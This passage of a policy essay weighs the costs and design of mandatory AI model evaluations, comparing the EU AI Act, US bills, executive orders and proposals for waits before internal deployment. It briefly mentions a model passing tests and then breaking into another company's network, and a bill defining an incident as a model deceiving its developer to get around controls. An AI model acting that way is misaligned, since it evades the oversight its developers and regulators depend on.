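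Incident reporting is a check on the evaluations. If a model passes an evaluation and then breaks into another company's network, officials have a specific failure to investigate. Over time, such cases would help them estimate how many dangerous models the evaluations miss. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

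Deciding what to report can be difficult. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the scope of this duty is uncertain. OpenAI didn't report an incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and this uncertainty may be why. It also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach in Australia.

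A broader definition would catch more of these cases, but also so many minor ones that officials would need staff to sort them. Incident counts are vulnerable to Goodhart's law too. If regulators treat a low count as proof of safety, a company that looks hard for problems will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Regulators could reduce the incentive to avoid looking by being lenient with companies that report promptly and punishing those that conceal an incident.

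### Voluntary tests drift too

Most of the evidence of drift in AI comes from tests that no law required. No one required OpenAI to train GPT-4 on benchmark data, and it wrote its safety framework before California made such documents binding. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies usually put releasing a model ahead of their safety commitments when the two conflict. It would therefore be unfair to compare a required test that has decayed for years with a new voluntary one.

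A developer can quickly replace a voluntary test that is outdated or drop one that is inconvenient. A legal requirement makes a test harder to drop but slower to improve. It may also make developers more tempted to game the score, since more depends on passing, although they already want good scores to impress customers and investors.

Whether voluntary or required testing catches more dangerous models depends on how many models are tested as well as how good the tests are. Suppose a voluntary test catches 60% of the dangerous models it examines, but developers use it on only half of all dangerous models. It catches 30% overall, less than a required test that covers every model but has decayed to catching 40%. If developers used the voluntary test on 80% of dangerous models, it would catch 48%, more than the required test. The developers most likely to skip a test may also have the most dangerous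 models, which would favor a requirement.

Officials could measure how far required evaluations have turned into paperwork by giving a new, unannounced test to a random sample of models that had already passed, some under a legal requirement and some under a company's own policy. The West Virginia researchers did much the same for diesel cars and needed to test only three.

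## Which proposals count their own costs

Legislators have to decide on a requirement before anyone can retest models to see what it achieved. They can still check whether a proposal answers the six questions on the checklist: who carries out the evaluation, what it costs to run, what it delays, what work it displaces, how people will behave once it is required, and whether anyone has costed the alternative in the same way. None of the main proposals clearly answers all six. Several contain clauses that would keep a cost down but don't estimate it.

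Suppose a law gives officials at most 30 days to test a model before release. If the model would be worth $20 million a day to users beyond what they already have, the wait could cost them up to $600 million. If it would be worth $2 million a day, the wait could cost them up to $60 million. Legislators who know only the time limit therefore can't tell whether the test is worth the wait. But a limit is useful even when nobody knows the daily value, because it stops a slow agency from taking a year.

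A bill also shouldn't fail the test just because its text contains no estimates. The text sets out instructions, and sponsors usually argue for the bill in announcements, hearings and committee reports, so the checklist applies to what they say there.

### What the texts require

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can release a model without waiting for approval, but the European Commission can restrict it later. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model and, in many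 cases, to have outside evaluators test it.

Three U.S. bills would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one that would require every covered developer to get approval before release. Licensed private auditors would check the models.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on private auditors, but Hashim and colleagues describe the latest version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original in July as H.R. 9925. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. The July bill gave an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, even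 during development. Sexton objected that nobody had to decide before release whether a model was safe enough.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act goes furthest. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Such limits could cost far more than any test, because they could delay every later model as well as the one under review. An estimate of what evaluations cost should therefore list the cost of these limits separately from the cost of testing.

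The five principles Amodei proposed in November are an early outline of possible legislation. His company has adopted its own waiting period. Sexton's memo for Third Way describes what a mandatory review should look like but leaves open whether CAISI or private auditors would run it.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up the current US system of voluntary reviews of up to 30 days. Castro would keep testing voluntary and give CAISI more money.

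### How they answer the six questions

In the table, "limited" means that a text restricts a cost without estimating it. The entries for the bills, the principles and the executive order come from sponsors' summaries and published accounts. "Not shown" means that the answer isn't in those sources, though it may be in a full text or a later estimate.

| Text | Who carries it out? | Cost to run | Delay | Displaced work | Behavior | Alternative |
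|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes: developers, outside evaluators, AI Office | No: official estimate covers other systems | Limited: no approval needed | No: no staffing estimate | Partly: code calls for outside evaluators | No: options compared before frontier duties existed |
| FRONTIER Act | Partly: auditors, few of whom exist yet | Not shown: no price | Limited: no routine approval | Not shown: no staffing estimate | Partly: July bill ordered checks on auditors' independence | Not shown: no costed comparison |
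| MONITOR Act | Partly: auditors and a new regulator | Not shown: no price | Not shown: approval needed, no deadline given | Not shown: no staffing estimate | Not shown: no safeguards described | Not shown: no costed comparison |
| SAFE AI Act | Partly: government evaluators, number unknown | Not shown: no price | Not shown: officials could block release | Not shown: no staffing estimate | Partly: developers don't pay a chosen auditor | Partly: faults self-regulation, no figures |
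| Sexton | Partly: CAISI or auditors | Partly: $100 million or more for CAISI | Partly: names it, no estimate | No: not discussed | Partly: names political pressure and lenient auditors | Partly: describes present failings, no figures |
| Amodei | Partly: outside and embedded evaluators | Not shown: no price | Partly: calls six weeks substantial | Limited: company's own wait spares safety research | Partly: companies stay liable | Partly: argues against a halt, no figures |
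| June executive order | Partly: government, on unclear procedures | Not shown: no price | Limited: up to 30 days | Not shown: no staffing estimate | Not shown: standards unclear | Not shown: no costed comparison |
| Castro | Yes: CAISI, with developers | No: more money, amount unstated | No: considers delay only under a gate | No: not discussed | Partly: foresees pressure through contracts | Partly: criticizes a gate, no figures |

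The column on displaced work is the emptiest because neither supporters nor opponents have estimated it. This is partly excusable, since no developer has published the staff records needed for an estimate. But a sponsor could still say how many evaluators a bill requires and where they might come from. For the SAFE AI Act, even assuming ten evaluators at each of five companies would give critics a number to dispute.

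Sexton names more costs than anyone else in the table. He warns that agencies can take years to act, that the White House could misuse power over releases, and that private auditors could become rubber stamps and would have more trouble than officials seeing classified information. Apart from the $100 million, he puts no figures on these costs. He concludes that any mechanism meeting his criteria would improve on the present volatility. That may well be true, but one criterion is that the process not be so onerous that it deters competition. This rules out overly costly reviews by definition and leaves open what a real review would cost.

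Castro does no better from the other side. He says that approval would bring delays, uncertainty and compliance costs, and estimates none of them.

Clear answers about who does the work also matter because the other answers depend on them. Nobody can price an evaluation when both its method and its evaluator are unknown. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules described how it would override state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models.

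### Clauses that keep costs down

The most direct limit on delay is a deadline after which a developer may release its model if officials haven't objected. American merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. To stop it, they normally have to go to court. But officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, which often adds months. A similar deadline for AI models would therefore need a limit on extensions.

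Hashim and colleagues mention no such deadline in the MONITOR Act. Without one, users wait longer for new models when the regulator falls behind, but a deadline could allow the release of a dangerous model that might injure people before anyone has finished checking it. Legislators could reduce both risks by letting officials extend the deadline once, for a stated reason, and by giving the regulator enough staff.

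Sexton wants any decision to block or release a model to be "time-bound and reversible to whatever extent possible," though the release of an open-weight model can't be reversed. Such a rule would mainly reduce the cost of false alarms. In the earlier invented example, 90-day blocks on safe models cost an average of about $180 million per model tested. If blocks expired after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence, the average would fall to about $60 million. But a block on a dangerous model would also expire if officials couldn't document the problem in time, even if the developer hadn't fixed it.

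He would also stage releases so that people who defend critical infrastructure get a model first. As with the GPT-5.6 preview, some users would avoid the wait.

Thresholds reduce costs by exempting developers or models. The July FRONTIER Act required every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model's abilities, intended uses and risks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), while some duties applied only to large or very large developers. A small company's model can also be dangerous, so a size threshold saves money partly by leaving some dangers unexamined.

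The EU's threshold depends on training computation instead. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary models. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The code also reduces the duties for a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, one the developer has already evaluated. A signatory that searches for qualified outside evaluators and finds none can go ahead without them. This avoids a delay, but it also weakens the evaluation when a law has made evaluators scarcer.

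A late start can also limit costs. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The delay would give developers and evaluators time to prepare, but if models last only 10 to 15 months, as Chilson estimates, today's models would probably be out of use before anyone had to evaluate them. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem.

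Federal law can also save money by replacing differing state rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have set a uniform national standard. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, and Amodei also thinks federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. If two states then required different tests of the same danger, a developer might pay for both. The extra cost would be modest if the states accepted each other's results, and companies already work under similar laws in California and New York. Keeping state laws also guards against a weak federal regulator.

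Some clauses affect behavior more than cost. In the text from Rep. Trahan's office, the July bill's definition of a critical safety incident included a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, but only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior." This exception is good because a developer that searches hard for deception in its tests wouldn't have to report each discovery as an incident, so it would have less reason to stop looking. The same bill ordered the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether AI auditors had stayed independent of the companies they audit.

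The July bill's fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could bring a fine of up to $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. A company that expected to earn more than $1 million a day by releasing early might still find it cheaper to pay the fine, unless the Secretary suspended the model.

Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits, in a passage that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses. If developers could still be sued, they would have a reason to look for dangers that the required tests missed.

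### Waiting before using a model internally

Lotz reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier," Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this experiment as a small first step toward the speed limit he proposes for AI that improves itself. The wait doesn't delay public release or stop researchers from using the model for safety work.

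The cost depends on how much faster the new model makes research. If it speeds research up by 10%, researchers who spend 14 days with the old model fall about 1.3 days behind where they would have been. If it speeds research up by 50%, they fall about 4.7 days behind. If the next model is delayed by the same amount, and each day is worth $20 million to users, the wait costs about $25 million in the first case and $93 million in the second. The wait would cost the most when AI was speeding up its own development fastest, which is also when supporters think a pause is most valuable.

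annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal version. A legislature would set a minimum wait, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, before a company could use a new version of a model for anything except safety testing. The developer would first file a short digital fingerprint of the exact version with an auditor, which would start the clock. In an emergency, the auditor could clear one version early to deal with a specific incident.

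The wait wouldn't apply to models below a minimum level of ability or to small improvements, and a company could keep training a version while it waited. annawang considered blocking the training of the next version as well, but rejected this partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and partly because improvements in method would pile up during the delay. This is an unusually careful account of how people might respond to a rule. But the rule only sets a waiting time, so a company could spend the 10 days doing very little testing. A 90-day wait for a model that speeds up research by 50% would also leave researchers 30 days behind.

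### A testing framework that stayed secret

The White House finalized the framework for its voluntary reviews in August 2026. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't released it. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) described a letter in which Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the arrangement, citing unpredictable decisions and "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security.

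Officials have good reason to hide the questions in a test, and sometimes the details of a dangerous ability. But they could publish who does the testing, what starts the 30 days, what result would lead them to ask for a delay, and how a company can object, without helping anyone cheat. A framework that keeps these secret can't pass the checklist, even if it includes careful estimates of every cost, because outsiders can't check them.

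Secrecy also raises the cost of the review itself, because developers can't plan around rules they haven't seen. OpenAI had much the same problem with GPT-5.6. If officials brief the largest developers privately, newcomers are at a disadvantage. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether officials treat two companies alike, which was Sexton's main complaint about Fable 5.

Members of both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seeking similar information about that case, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked about his department's legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria for restoring access. A statute could require the regulator to publish all of these in advance. That would also make the comparison with voluntary testing fairer, since Castro's alternative depends on how the government conducts these reviews.

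### When American agencies have to count costs

American agencies usually have to weigh costs and benefits before they issue a major rule. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, requires them to compare a rule with reasonable alternatives, including having no rule, and to send the analysis to a White House office for review. The full requirement generally applies to rules that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The Biden administration raised that threshold to $200 million, and the Trump administration returned it to $100 million in 2025. Twenty evaluations at $5 million each would reach the current threshold, as would a five-day delay to a single model worth $20 million a day.

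An analysis of required evaluations would have to start with a baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule. If a developer already spends $4 million on testing and the rule would require $5 million, the rule adds only $1 million in costs, and the analysis can credit it only with the additional dangers that the extra testing finds. The analysis should also count the cost to the government, the benefits users lose through delay and false alarms, and the value of research that evaluators would otherwise have done. Under Circular A-4, the official guidance, agencies should measure costs by what people give up, so the total should include lost research and late access even though they aren't direct expenses.

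Under the same guidance, agencies focus on effects within the United States and report effects abroad separately. An analysis could therefore leave both the benefits to a hospital in Kenya and the damage from a cyberattack there out of its main total.

Agencies can do this without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. When they can't put a figure on a benefit, Circular A-4 suggests calculating how large it would have to be for the rule to break even. For rules against terrorism, the Department of Homeland Security has estimated how often a rule would have to prevent an attack to justify its cost. The break-even condition for delaying a model is the same kind of calculation. The Commerce Department could publish break-even figures for a 5-day and a 30-day review and explain why it thought the risk was above or below them.

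In practice, many of these analyses are a few pages of general discussion that an agency writes after choosing its rule. White House reviewers can ask for changes but rarely send a rule back. Courts offer some protection against weak analysis. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency acted unreasonably by treating cost as irrelevant when it decided to regulate power plants' toxic emissions. But judges generally check whether an agency gave sensible reasons and rarely replace its estimates with their own.

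By contrast, another executive order, from January 2025, requires agencies to offset the cost of each new rule by repealing at least ten old ones. Benefits don't count toward the offset, so a rule costing $100 million would need the same savings whether it prevented $1 million of harm or $10 billion. This is the reverse of the free-lunch fallacy, because it treats not having a rule as free. The order exempts rules that concern national security, an exemption that might cover some evaluations.

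Much of what the bills would do could not be subject to this analysis. Executive Order 12866 doesn't bind Congress, so if a statute spells out the duty to test, no agency has to justify that duty. Once a committee has approved a bill, the Congressional Budget Office usually estimates what it would cost the government, along with any large costs to companies. It doesn't weigh those costs against the harm the bill might prevent, and its figure for companies covers mainly the cost of complying, not what their customers lose by waiting.

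A law can also bar an agency from considering cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act doesn't allow the Environmental Protection Agency to consider cost when it sets national air quality standards. If Congress told a regulator to approve only models that met a fixed standard of safety, courts might read that law the same way. Sponsors who want the regulator to weigh delay against risk should say so in the bill.

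Even under a law that requires weighing costs, the analysis would cover the general rules. A decision to approve or block one company's model normally isn't a rule, so it wouldn't need its own analysis, even though the cost of a long delay comes from such decisions. The same is true of an emergency order under the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but due process gives a company a fair hearing and doesn't require an estimate of what its users lose.

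The present American system makes it easiest to avoid counting costs. A president doesn't have to analyze the costs of an executive order, a voluntary review isn't a rule, and the government's directive on Fable 5 targeted one company. The main export control law also exempts most actions under it from public comment and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court. A statute that led to published rules would probably make the government count more of the costs than it does now, even if it counted them in a mediocre way.

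### What the European Commission assessed

The Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. As Demsetz asked, it compared several options, from a voluntary label to rules for all AI systems, and estimated what compliance would cost. But it based its estimate for high-risk systems on a typical one that cost about €170,000 to develop, roughly a thousandth of what Google spent training Gemini.

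The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act didn't assess required evaluations of frontier models, because the proposed law contained no special duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal. The EU's member governments and the European Parliament added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and settled the duties for the most advanced ones in December 2023. EU institutions had agreed in 2016 that Parliament and the governments would assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they considered it appropriate. They added these duties without a new impact assessment.

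The EU never officially estimated the cost of the frontier evaluations its law now requires. This is partly excusable, because few people in 2021 expected such models so soon, and a long study in 2023 might have delayed the law until it was no longer useful. The principle of proportionality also requires the AI Office to consider the burden each time it demands an evaluation, which limits costs on an ongoing basis but doesn't provide an estimate of the total.

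The Commission has to report by August 2029 on how the Act is working. Developers already send the AI Office reports on their most advanced models, so the Office could ask them to add what each evaluation cost, how many staff hours it took and how many days it delayed the release. By 2029 the Office would have three years of figures, which American legislators could also use.
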